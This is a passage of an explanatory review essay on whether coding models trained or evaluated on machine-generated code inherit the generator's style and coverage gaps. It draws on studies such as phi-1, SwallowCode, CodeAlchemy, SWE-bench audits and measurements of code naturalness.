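# Generated code as training and test data: do coding models inherit the habits of its generators?

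## The question and the concepts it needs

Generated code, or synthetic code, is program text that a machine, the *generator*, produces. The generator may be a language model, an agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files over many steps) or a simple program that applies fixed editing rules. People who build coding models use generated code for training because it is cheap and they can specify its topic and difficulty. They also use it for testing because a generator can supply bugs with known fixes faster than people can collect them. Both uses raise the question of whether a model learns the regularities of the generator instead of real software practice, meaning the code, bugs, tests and changes that arise when people build and maintain programs.

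Suppose a company trains a model on several million short Python functions, all written by a stronger model. Each function does one thing, has a neat description at the top, uses snake_case names such as `user_count`, and comes with a test that passes. The company then uses the model on a fifteen-year-old repository. Half the modules use camelCase names such as `userCount`, because the first maintainer came from Java. One helper function exists in three versions, and other code depends on a bug in one of them. When asked to add a field to an export format, the model writes a clean new function in the wrong naming style, next to an old function that already did most of the job. It also fixes the bug that other code depends on. The company could not have predicted these mistakes from the model's excellent scores on tidy test problems.

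Something similar happens with real agents, though the cause is harder to pin down. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) follows agents through successive changes to existing projects. In one project, an agent had to make a module work under Python 3. Its change passed the tests for that task and for the next one. But the agent had repaired only the places the tests exercised, and later commits relied on an alias that was supposed to hold across the whole module. Eight of ten tests then failed on undefined names, in code unrelated to the task. When the same agent started from the human developers' earlier patches, it solved the later task.

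That case doesn't show that generated training data was the cause, because a prompt alone can make an agent ignore the surrounding code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, on projects whose instruction file conflicted with the existing code. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that matched the code by 87 percentage points, to 91.4% of 720 choices. The agents were able to follow the local style, but the original instructions had led them away from it.

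### Three separate claims

The worry about generated code contains three claims:

- *The style claim:* a model copies the generator's surface habits, such as its names, comments and layout.
- *The coverage claim:* a model does badly on kinds of code that the generator rarely or never writes, such as half-finished migrations or bugs that other code depends on.
- *The measurement claim:* a model's test scores misstate how it would perform on real work.

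Any of these claims can be true without the others. A model might copy a generator's wordy comments but still handle all messy legacy code, in which case the damage is cosmetic. It might match local style but still fail on timing bugs, because no generator ever gave it an example of one. The measurement claim can be true even without copying, because a benchmark of tidy problems will overstate the ability of even a model that learned only from human code.

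### Training stages and kinds of generator

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one). In *pre-training*, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of code and documentation. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, notes that this material supplies broad programming knowledge along with noise, outdated interfaces and insecure habits. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples, often instructions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, a scorer such as a test suite grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

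Generated code can enter at any of these stages, but its effect should differ between them. Pre-training and fine-tuning train the model to reproduce the text, including its quirks. In reinforcement learning, the generated part is often the task and its tests, while the model writes its own solutions. The generator's naming style then has less influence on the model, but its choice of problems can still influence it strongly.

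Generators themselves come in four kinds, which leave different amounts of human material in the result:

- A program with fixed mutation rules takes working code and alters it mechanically, for instance by turning `<` into `<=`. Human code survives almost intact, and the list of rules sets the full range of bugs.
- A model that writes from a prompt supplies everything, from the structure down to the variable names.
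- A model that rewrites human code usually keeps the purpose and much of the logic, and replaces names, comments and layout.
- An agent that works inside a repository produces a whole session: the files it read, the commands it ran, its failed attempts and its final patch.

Agent sessions also contain traces of the environment the agent runs in. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent with synthesised tasks, lists patterns that look suspicious but are harmless. In tasks from the Sphinx project, for example, about 200 of 220 submitted patches contained byte-identical edits to configuration files. Those edits came from the container (the packaged environment in which the agent ran), not from the agent's behaviour. A student model trained on the raw patches would repeatedly see edits that no developer or model had chosen to make.

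### The naturalness of software

Measuring code by its predictability goes back to *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012). Hindle, Barr and colleagues argued there that programming languages permit enormous variety, but that people mostly write simple, repetitive programs, which a statistical model can therefore predict. They called this property *naturalness*, by analogy with natural language.

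Their tool was the n-gram model, which estimates the probability of the next token by counting what followed the previous few tokens in a training corpus. They trained it on 90% of the lines in a corpus, tested it on the remaining 10%, repeated this for ten random splits, and computed the *cross-entropy*. For a program $s$ with tokens $a_1 \ldots a_n$ and a model $M$, this is

$$H_M(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_M(a_i \mid a_1 \ldots a_{i-1}).$$

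The result is an average number of bits per token. It is zero if the model gave every actual token probability 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. *Perplexity* is the same quantity on another scale, $2^{H_M(s)}$, and is effectively the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, because most of the words in the text are "red".

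Hindle and colleagues measured just under 8 bits per token for English text with the longest contexts, and far less for ten open-source Java projects, below 2 bits in some cases. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) puts the usual difference between Java and English at 3 to 4 bits, which makes Java 8 to 16 times as predictable. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found the same difference across many programming and human languages. Strict grammar accounts for only part of it, and the paper's evidence suggests that people also choose to write code more repetitively than they write English.

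Hindle and colleagues' most important finding for generated code came from training a model on each of ten Java projects and testing it on the other nine. The model always predicted the other projects less well than it predicted lines from its own project that had been left out of training. Each project has its own vocabulary and local patterns beyond the rules of Java. The model in the invented case failed to pick these up.

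### Comparing two sources of code

Cross-entropy scores one text under one model. To compare two sources, say human code and generated code, researchers treat each as a probability distribution over patterns. Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*, sets out the standard definitions. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of pattern $i$ in human code and $q_i$ its frequency in generated code. The entropy of human code is $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, and its cross-entropy under a model that has learned $q$ is $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i$. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the difference between them:

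$$\mathrm{KL}(p:q) = H(p,q) - H(p) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It gives the extra bits per pattern that a model pays for having learned from the wrong source. The value changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places, and it is infinite if human code contains a pattern that generated code never does. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each source with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

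$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p:m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q:m).$$

It is symmetric and, in bits, always lies between 0 and 1.

Naming style is a realistic example because *Code Fingerprints* (2026) uses the share of snake_case variables in Java programs to help tell models apart. Suppose that names in human code are 60% snake_case and 40% camelCase, while names in the generator's code are 90% snake_case and 10% camelCase.

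| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Entropy of human names, $H(p)$ | 0.97 bits |
| Cross-entropy of human names under a model of generated names, $H(p,q)$ | 1.42 bits (perplexity 2.68) |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p:q)$ | 0.45 bits |
| Cross-entropy of generated names under a model of human names, $H(q,p)$ | 0.80 bits (perplexity 1.74) |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q:p)$ | 0.33 bits |
| $\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$ | 0.09 bits |

A model that guessed between the two styles at even odds would have a perplexity of 2. The model that learned from the generator has a higher perplexity than that on human names, because its confident predictions about camelCase are wrong. The model of human names, however, predicts generated names better than human ones (0.80 bits against 0.97). Low perplexity therefore shows that code is predictable, and code can be predictable because it lacks human variety. *What is the Difference Between Me and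 You?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in real code.

If the generator never writes camelCase, $\mathrm{KL}(p:q)$ becomes infinite, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises only to 0.24 bits. This illustrates the coverage claim that a missing pattern can be disastrous for a model that encounters it and still raise a bounded average only modestly.

Averages over many projects can also hide mismatches with individual projects. If half of all projects use only snake_case and the other half only camelCase, a generator that chooses between them with equal probability for each name matches the overall frequencies exactly. Both divergences are then zero, but the generator's code fits none of the projects. A small *distributional gap* (the difference between how often patterns occur in generated and in human code) is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow the conventions of the repository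 it is working in.

### What a benchmark score measures

None of these quantities measures whether code works, so researchers run tests. The usual measure is *pass@1*, the share of tasks for which a model's single attempt passes the tests. It does not depend on how readable the code is or whether it duplicates a helper function.

SWE-bench Verified applies this kind of scoring to real repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as 500 problems that engineers selected from a larger set drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue (a bug report or request) and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch without seeing the tests. The patched code should pass both the tests that failed on the old code and those that already passed.

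Faulty tests lower scores on this benchmark and leaked answers raise them, even though its code and bugs come from humans. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

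Passing the tests is also easier than getting a patch accepted by a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged). They rejected some patches for poor style or failure to follow the repository's standards, and others because the code broke something else or left the issue unsolved. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, and the newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on ability. The result supports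 the measurement claim in its general form, but leaves open whether *generated* tests and tasks make the error larger.

### Real practice is an approximation too

Studies that compare generated code with "real" code nearly always use code from public repositories, which leaves out most of companies' internal code, throwaway scripts and uncommitted drafts. For example, Hindle and colleagues used ten Java projects and a set of Ubuntu packages, and SWE-bench Verified uses 12 Python projects. A generator whose output differs from public code might be closer to the code inside a bank, and these comparisons would not detect that.

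Collections of human-written code also become outdated. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compares model output with an archive of human answers and warns that the highly voted answers drift further from current practice every year. Part of any measured gap may therefore reflect a change in habits over time. Real material also does not always make a good test. In another analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that people wrote issues and patches to work with each other, often over long discussions, so the description, merged code and tests may not match well enough to form a self-contained task.

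### Inheritance and shared ancestry

Many training pipelines have a *teacher*, the model that generates the data, and a *student*, the model that trains on it. *Inheritance* means that the student has a habit because it was in the generated data. Finding the same habit in both models doesn't prove inheritance, because it could also come from *shared ancestry*, where each model learned the habit from the same public repositories during pre-training.

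An example from He and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a student model inherited a habit from its teacher or learned it from human code. A piece of training code and a piece of model output, written for different tasks, both use `urllib2`, a library that exists in Python 2 but not in Python 3. If a teacher wrote the training code, the student may have copied it. But plenty of human code from the Python 2 years also uses `urllib2`, so the student could have learned it there without being trained on the teacher's output.

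*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect machine-written code, offers three hypotheses for why different models write similar code: they train on overlapping human code, they share much the same architecture, and contest problems allow only a few valid solutions. Any of these would also make a student model resemble its teacher, even if the student never trained on generated code.

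Researchers need a control to tell the explanations apart. They can take two copies of one pre-trained model, train one on the teacher's solutions and the other on human solutions to the same tasks, and give both the same prompts. A habit that appears only in the copy trained on the teacher's solutions is good evidence of inheritance. The evidence is stronger if the habit is rare in human code and peculiar to that teacher, since a model could have learned a common habit, such as writing a comment above a function, from almost any source. The distinction also matters for repeated self-training, where the student becomes the next teacher and a loss of variety can compound from round to round, which is known as model collapse.

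He and colleagues found few studies that vary one property of the training data while holding the model and the prompting fixed. When a model's makers do not disclose its training data, outsiders cannot reliably trace a habit to its source.

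## How language models are used to write training code

Few companies disclose their training data, but several research groups have published their pipelines for generating it, including prompts, filters and test results. A developer collects *seed* material, such as a list of topics or real source files, and puts it into a prompt template. A generator samples text from that prompt, and a filter discards the samples that fail some check. Each step can introduce regularities into the data.

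The groups mostly test their models on two sets of small Python problems. In HumanEval, the model sees a function's opening line and docstring (the description at its top) and has to write the rest. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Programs) has tasks of similar size. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but tests the answers more thoroughly. These problems are easy for today's leading models, but small models trained on different data still score differently on them. Scores in this section are pass@1, in percent, unless otherwise noted.

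### Textbooks, exercises and seeds

The best-known early case is phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, which *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes. The researchers pre-trained it on about 6 billion tokens of filtered public code and under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks generated by GPT-3.5, then fine-tuned it on 180 million tokens of exercises, also from GPT-3.5. They objected that many ordinary public code files depend on other files, contain only boilerplate, or have only a little logic, hidden in a long undocumented function. They wanted data that was, like a good textbook, "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced".

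Their filter began with GPT-4, which rated about 100,000 files by educational value for a student learning basic coding concepts. A small classifier then extended the ratings to the full collection of more than 35 million files and samples. One highly rated file contains a few short functions for measuring distances between vectors, each with a docstring. A low-rated file sets up the internal fields of a text editor plug-in. A beginner would learn little from the plug-in, but code like it is common in real repositories and has to be maintained. The filter therefore narrows the training data before the generator writes any code.

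A 350-million-parameter model levelled off at 12.2% on HumanEval when trained on unfiltered code, but reached 17.7% on filtered code after far less training. Adding the generated textbooks raised the score to 20.1%, a smaller gain than filtering the human-written code had produced. The largest gain came from the generated exercises, which took the larger model from 29% to 50.6%. Each exercise is a docstring with a function to complete, the same format as HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues checked the exercises for near-copies of HumanEval problems, but such a check does not remove the advantage of training in the test's format.

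Gunasekar and colleagues warned that simply asking a model for a coding textbook or a set of exercises repeatedly produces the same concepts and solutions with minor changes. They therefore varied the topic and intended audience of the textbooks, and constrained the function names in the exercises. This makes the output more diverse, but only in the ways the designers thought to vary it.

OSS-Instruct, the method behind the Magicoder models of 2023, takes its seeds from real code instead. According to *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026), the prompt contains a snippet of open-source code, and the generator writes a new coding problem from it. The snippet can broaden coverage by bringing in a library or a kind of task that nobody would have put on a list of topics. It has less effect on style, because the generator still writes both the problem and the solution, and so determines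 the names, the layout and what counts as a finished answer.

### What sampling leaves out

Even with good seeds, developers usually narrow a generator's output through its sampling settings. They lower the *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and apply *top-p sampling*, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach $p$. Gupta and colleagues generated their data with a temperature of 0.7 and $p = 0.95$.

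Apply those settings to the earlier example of a generator that gives snake_case a probability of 90% and camelCase 10%. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power $1/0.7$ and rescales, so the new probability of camelCase is

$$\frac{0.1^{1/0.7}}{0.1^{1/0.7} + 0.9^{1/0.7}} \approx 0.04.$$

Snake_case now has 96% of the probability. That exceeds the 95% limit, so top-p sampling drops camelCase, which the model would have used for one name in ten without these sampling settings. The effect is rarely this clear-cut in practice, because real names consist of several tokens and depend on the surrounding code. Still, ordinary sampling settings can remove a rare pattern entirely, which is the case where the Kullback-Leibler divergence became infinite.

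Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, work out what this does to a mixture of real and generated data. They rank patterns by frequency and assume that the pattern at rank $i$ has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ in real data, with $\beta > 1$. The generator reproduces the patterns down to rank $k$ and nothing beyond. If a share $\pi$ of the training data is real, the probability of pattern $i$ in the mixture is

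$$q_i = \pi p_i + (1-\pi)\,p'_i, \qquad p'_i = 0 \text{ for } i > k.$$

A model needs roughly $k^\beta$ samples to see the common patterns. Rarer patterns occur only in the real data, so it needs roughly $k^\beta/\pi$ samples to start learning them, where $\pi$ is the fraction of the data that is real. With $k = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 1.5$ and 10% real data, these thresholds are about 32,000 and 320,000 samples. Between them the error hardly falls, because most new samples repeat patterns the model has already learned. A developer who stopped there could easily mistake the plateau for the limit of what the model can learn.

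Wang and colleagues observed the three phases on a toy arithmetic task (finding greatest common divisors) and in image classification. They did not test code, and they assumed a sharp cutoff for rare patterns, whereas a real generator reduces them more gradually.

### SwallowCode: rewriting human code

Writing code from nothing requires seeds for every kind of programming, and Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, saw no established way to choose them. They rewrote human code instead, hoping to keep its variety. Their dataset, SwallowCode, contains 16.1 billion tokens of Python. It started as about 41 million public files, which went through four stages:

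1. *Syntax filtering* drops every file that Python 3.10 cannot compile, about one in ten. Among the casualties is any Python 2 file with an old-style `print` statement, although a file that merely imports `urllib2` still compiles.
2. *Linter filtering* drops files that score below 7 out of 10 on pylint, a program that checks code against rules of good practice. This removes another third. The researchers switched off pylint's warning about unconventional names, so a camelCase function could survive.
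3. *Style-guided rewriting* gives each file to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, with ten criteria drawn from Google's Python style guide. They include descriptive names, type annotations, docstrings, small functions and error handling. The model rates the code, suggests improvements and writes a new version.
4. *Self-contained optimisation rewriting* sends that version through the same model again. It removes dependencies on outside code, replaces slow algorithms, and turns code that is "too simple" into something "more educational and useful".

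Most of the generator's naming habits enter at the third stage. The pipeline also discards samples at this stage if the code, prompt and answer together exceed the model's context length (the amount of text it can handle at once), which removes long files.

The fourth stage does more than clean up code. It may turn a file that only prints a constant into a worked example of something else. If a file calls a helper defined elsewhere in its repository, this stage may copy the helper's code into the file. A model cannot learn from the resulting file how to find and reuse existing code, which is the skill missing in the invented case at the start.

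To test each stage, Fujii and colleagues continued pre-training Llama-3.1-8B for 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. They changed only the code between runs.

| Code in the training mix | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Public Python files, unfiltered | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| After syntax filtering | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| After linter filtering | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| After style-guided rewriting | 48.6 | 41.1 |
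| After self-contained rewriting | 54.0 | 48.1 |

Scores varied by a point or two between checkpoints of the same run, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gains from rewriting are much too large to be explained by this variation. The final dataset also beat Stack-Edu, a set of public code filtered for educational value, by 17.0 points on HumanEval and 16.1 on HumanEval+. A shorter experiment with another base model, Qwen2-7B, showed a gain of 10.3 points on each benchmark.

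This is strong evidence that the rewritten code caused the improvement, but weaker evidence about which property of the code did so. Rewriting made the style uniform, but it also added the docstrings and type annotations that HumanEval problems contain, and it transferred some of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge to an 8-billion-parameter model. The rewriter's own training data may also have included HumanEval. Fujii and colleagues found no close copies of the problems in SwallowCode. They tested for subtler leakage through the rewriter with a benchmark newer than the rewriter's training data, but that benchmark tested mathematics rather than code.

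The checks also do not establish that the rewritten programs behave like the originals. Syntax errors remained in only 0.46% of a sample of 100,000 files, but a program without syntax errors can still do the wrong thing.

### When a clean name is the wrong name

Style-guided rewriting lowered the score on MBPP by about 10 points. MBPP contains functions with names such as `is_Power_Of_Two` and `differ_At_One_Bit_Pos`, but the model had learned from SwallowCode to write `is_power_of_two`. The tests called the original name and stopped with an "is not defined" error. Fujii and colleagues concluded that MBPP penalises a model for following Python's conventions, and dropped it from their evaluation.

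They have a point, since a model can find the algorithm and still get a capital letter wrong. But a function's name is part of its interface. If other code calls `is_Power_Of_Two`, a function called `is_power_of_two` won't work, even if it follows the style guide. A developer in the fifteen-year-old repository would have hit the same error.

The result also meets much of the standard for inheritance. Two copies of one base model differed only in their code data, and one learned a habit that the rewriting had introduced. Although the habit was stylistic, it broke the program.

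### CodeAlchemy: five ways to use a file

CodeAlchemy is a much larger project from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, covering 15 programming languages. Gupta and colleagues produced over 500 billion tokens of generated data, plus 350 billion tokens of the generator's reasoning. Nearly all of it comes from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They start from real source files and use them in five ways, each with its own regularity:

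| Strategy | What the generator writes | Regularity it brings |
|---|---|---|
| CodeEnhance | A cleaner version of a human file, with tests and documentation | One official style per language, and examples for every function |
| CodeQA | Short problems with solutions, inspired by the file | Five formats modelled on well-known benchmarks |
| CodeDev | Requests a developer might make about the file, with answers | The generator's idea of what developers ask, one file at a time |
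| CodeDialogue | Follow-up questions and replies | Each question builds on a gap or problem in the last reply |
| CodeTrace | A program that logs its own execution, with the log | Only programs that behave identically on every run |

The filters reinforce these patterns. For CodeDev, gpt-oss-20b wrote the requests, answered them, and then rated the requests for validity, difficulty and training value. Filtering kept 62 million of the 265 million pairs. The dataset therefore excludes the kinds of requests that the model never writes, as well as those it writes but underrates.

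CodeTrace ran each program three times in a sandbox without network access and discarded it if the logs were empty or differed between runs. This filter is sensible if the aim is to predict what a program will do, but it also excludes programs that wait for a server or depend on the timing of two threads, where some of the hardest real bugs occur.

In the abstract, Gupta and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter models score 83.5% on HumanEval and have a win rate of 8.09% on DevEval, their own test of developer tasks. The two figures come from different versions of the model and measure different things, so they don't show that a model that does well on tidy exercises fails at real work.

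The model that scored 83.5% had been further fine-tuned on 5 million Python tasks. The 8.09% figure comes from the version before that fine-tuning, which scored 46.3% on HumanEval. A model with the same fine-tuning but only human code in the preceding stage scored 76.8%, so CodeAlchemy's data accounts for 6.7 points of the 83.5%.

The win rate is the share of tasks on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference answer from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with ties counting as half. It does not measure how many tasks the model solved. Losing most comparisons with a far larger model is unremarkable. Granite 4.0, which has 32 billion parameters, won only 2%, and the version trained on human code won none.

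DevEval is also weak evidence about real software practice. Its tasks came from running the CodeDev pipeline on files outside the training set, so the same model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote both the test's questions and most of the student's training data. It also acted as the judge. The rankings stayed the same when Claude was the judge, so favouritism is unlikely to explain them, but this check doesn't show that the tasks resemble the ones developers bring.

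The experiments show that models improve most at the format they train on. On a test of predicting execution logs, scored out of 100 by overlap with the true log, a model trained only on CodeTrace data scored 13.55 and the human-code model scored 0.44. The CodeTrace model scored only 0.8% on MBPP. Models trained on CodeDev or CodeDialogue had the highest DevEval scores of the five, and the model trained on CodeEnhance scored almost zero.

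### How much human code to keep

The naming problem also appeared in CodeAlchemy, on a larger scale. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of human code scored 28.7% on HumanEval and 58.7% on MBPP. When trained on CodeEnhance's rewritten code instead, it scored 40.9% on HumanEval and 5.6% on MBPP.

Like Fujii and colleagues before them, Gupta and colleagues blame the mismatch between snake_case and MBPP's mixed-case names. Gupta and colleagues argue that the ability is intact because their best model reaches 63.2% on MBPP. But that model had much more varied training, so its score doesn't show what the CodeEnhance model could do. Capital letters alone also seem unlikely to explain a fall to 5.6%, because the model fails nearly all the tasks that the other model solves, and many MBPP functions have ordinary lower-case names. CodeEnhance's prompt calls for names that "clearly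 express intent", so the model may also have replaced short names with longer ones. Renaming the functions and running the tests again would show how much of the loss is due to names.

Whatever the exact cause, a little human code repairs much of the damage. In one series of runs on 10 billion tokens of Python, Gupta and colleagues added raw human code to a mixture of CodeEnhance and CodeQA:

| Share of human code | HumanEval | MBPP |
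|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.1 | 16.4 |
| 5% | 42.7 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 37.8 | 48.2 |

The MBPP score rises by 32 points, while the HumanEval score falls by 7. In a larger series that combined all five strategies, raising the share of human code from 0 to 20% lifted MBPP from 38.6% to 52.9% and left HumanEval at about 40%. Even within one project, then, the best ratio depends on the rest of the mixture and on whether the test rewards standard names or tolerance of odd ones.

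SwallowCode shows that mixing human and rewritten code is not always better than using rewritten code alone. Fujii and colleagues also trained a model on equal parts of linter-filtered human code and style-rewritten code. It scored 41.2% on HumanEval, 1.7 points above a model trained on the human code alone (39.5%) and 7.4 points below one trained on the rewritten code alone (48.6%).

The most systematic study of ratios concerns general text, not code. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text, generated text and mixtures of both. The generated text came from a 7-billion-parameter model that either rephrased web pages or wrote new textbook chapters. The researchers measured the models' average loss (the cross-entropy from the earlier section) on English text that excluded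 code and mathematics.

Training on generated text alone did not beat training on web text, and generated textbooks alone did notably worse. With one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, models reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at large data budgets. Raising the share of rephrased text from 33% to 67% made little difference. A mixture with 33% textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% stayed behind it. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30%, and the best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models and small data budgets.

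The difference between rephrased text and generated textbooks may also matter for code. Rephrasing keeps the content of a human document, as SwallowCode's style rewriting mostly does, while a textbook chapter takes little more than keywords from the web, as in phi-1. But Kang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to synthetic code, and the 30% figure should not be treated as a recipe for it. Their web text was also unfiltered, so a good filter might have provided part of the benefit of rephrasing.

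They also found that web text was closer to the test texts than any generated set was, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of single-token frequencies, but mixtures still gave a lower loss. A model can therefore gain from training data that looks less like its target, at least by this crude measure, so a difference in distribution alone is not a reason to reject generated data.

### Is regularity the benefit?

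These pipelines are designed to produce narrower, cleaner data, and there is a good argument for doing so. In the earlier naming example, changing the split between the two styles from 60/40 to 90/10 lowers the best average loss a model can reach on each choice from 0.97 bits to 0.47. The choice doesn't affect whether a program works, so a small model that uses less of its capacity to predict it might learn more about logic. Developers also limit this kind of variety themselves. Google's style guide, for example, came out of real software practice, and many teams would welcome a model that followed it without reminders.

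If uniform style were what helped, a rewriter that left more variety should help less. Gupta and colleagues have a result that points the other way. They repeated CodeEnhance's Python rewriting with two smaller Gemma 3 models from Google, and trained on 10 billion tokens of each version:

| Python training code | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Human code with a quality score above 4 | 29.9 | 53.4 |
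| gpt-oss-20b rewrite | 34.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B rewrite | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B rewrite | 32.9 | 57.7 |

Code from the 4-billion-parameter rewriter beat the human code on both tests, so HumanEval scores can rise without MBPP scores collapsing. Gupta and colleagues think that the smaller models left more of the original style in place, but they infer this from the scores and did not count names. The human code in the first row also does not exactly match the files used for the other rows. Even so, the result suggests that rewriting helps for some other reason, such as added documentation or clearer structure, and that uniform naming is a side effect developers could avoid.

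A developer who selected training data by apparent quality would miss that a student model trained on the gpt-oss-20b data scored only 5.6% on MBPP. When a larger OpenAI model compared samples with rewritten code from a rival dataset, it preferred the gpt-oss-20b version in 94% of cases and the Gemma 4B version in 44%.

Repeating narrow data also seems to stop helping sooner. After five passes over CodeEnhance, 600 billion tokens in all, the model scored 35.4% on HumanEval, down from 40.9% at 100 billion. Five passes over human code raised the score slightly, from 28.7% to 31.1%. After a single pass over a mixture of all five strategies, the model scored 46.3%, although the mixture contained no raw human code. Varying what the generator had to write made up for some of the missing human variety.

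That mixture provides the best evidence that generated code helps beyond the format of one benchmark. After the same fine-tuning, the model trained on the mixture scored higher than the human-code model on every test in the comparison, including MBPP (63.2% against 57.4%), competition problems (26.1% against 19.8%) and predicting the output of short programs (39.2% against 29.3%). The habit of renaming functions evidently did no lasting harm to its MBPP score. But CodeQA's templates include basic problems, competition problems and execution prediction, so these tests, too, resemble formats that the generator had to imitate.

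All of them are also self-contained. None requires a model to find a helper in another file, follow a local convention or leave alone a bug that other code depends on. Rewriting code to be self-contained removes examples of these from the training data. Gupta and colleagues leave tasks that span a whole repository to future work.

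## How generated code differs from human-written code

Gupta and colleagues had to infer from test scores how much their generators had changed the style of human code. Measuring this directly requires human and model versions of the same function. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo compared 787,562 such pairs: 285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C. The human functions come from more than 34,000 public GitHub repositories. Three models each wrote a version of every function from its original docstring.

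DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) were used for all three languages. The third model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20b for C, both from OpenAI. These models are weaker than today's best, but two of them produced existing training data. GPT-3.5 wrote the textbooks for phi-1, and gpt-oss-20b wrote nearly all of CodeAlchemy.

### Shorter and more uniform functions

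Improta and colleagues measured length in lines, leaving out blank lines and comments. They measured branching by *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each simple `if`. They also computed *Halstead volume*, $V = N \log_2 \eta$, where $N$ is the number of symbols (operators, names and values) in a function and $\eta$ is the number of distinct ones. This is the number of bits needed to write the function if every symbol takes the same number of bits.

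| Mean per function (human / average of three models) | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 611 / 274 |
| Java | 14.1 / 7.8 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 602 / 297 |
| C | 26.4 / 11.4 | 6.0 / 3.3 | 1,030 / 400 |

The generated functions are about half as long as the human ones and have 55 to 61% as much branching. They also vary less in length, with a standard deviation about a third of the human one in every language. Some of this uniformity comes from the experiment, which capped each answer at 512 tokens and excluded functions that did not parse. The generated set could therefore include few of the very long functions that widen the human spread.

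The models' code also contained fewer distinct tokens, 85 to 88% as many as the human code. Improta and colleagues interpret this as a sign of repetitive, template-like writing, but the evidence is weak because the models wrote only about half as much code, and a smaller body of code normally contains fewer distinct tokens.

The generated code scored better on the maintainability index, a standard measure of how easy code is to maintain. But the index is calculated from length, branching and Halstead volume, so short functions score well. Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are short because they leave out error handling, edge cases and input checks. That is plausible, but nobody ran the code to check, so some of the short functions may do the same job as longer human-written ones.

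### Predictable structure and varied names

Some models generate code that is more predictable than human code, but others don't. To measure naturalness, Improta and colleagues trained a separate n-gram model on code by each author, human or model, and tested it on held-out code by the same author. With six-token sequences, human Python had a cross-entropy of 5.06 bits per token. DeepSeek's Python was more predictable, at 4.31 bits, but GPT-3.5's was less predictable, at 5.26. In C, Qwen's code and human code were almost equally predictable, at 4.59 and 4.61 bits.

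When the researchers replaced every name and literal value with a placeholder for its role, such as "parameter" or "string", leaving only the structure, human code became the least predictable in all three languages. In Python it had about 0.95 bits per token, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek.

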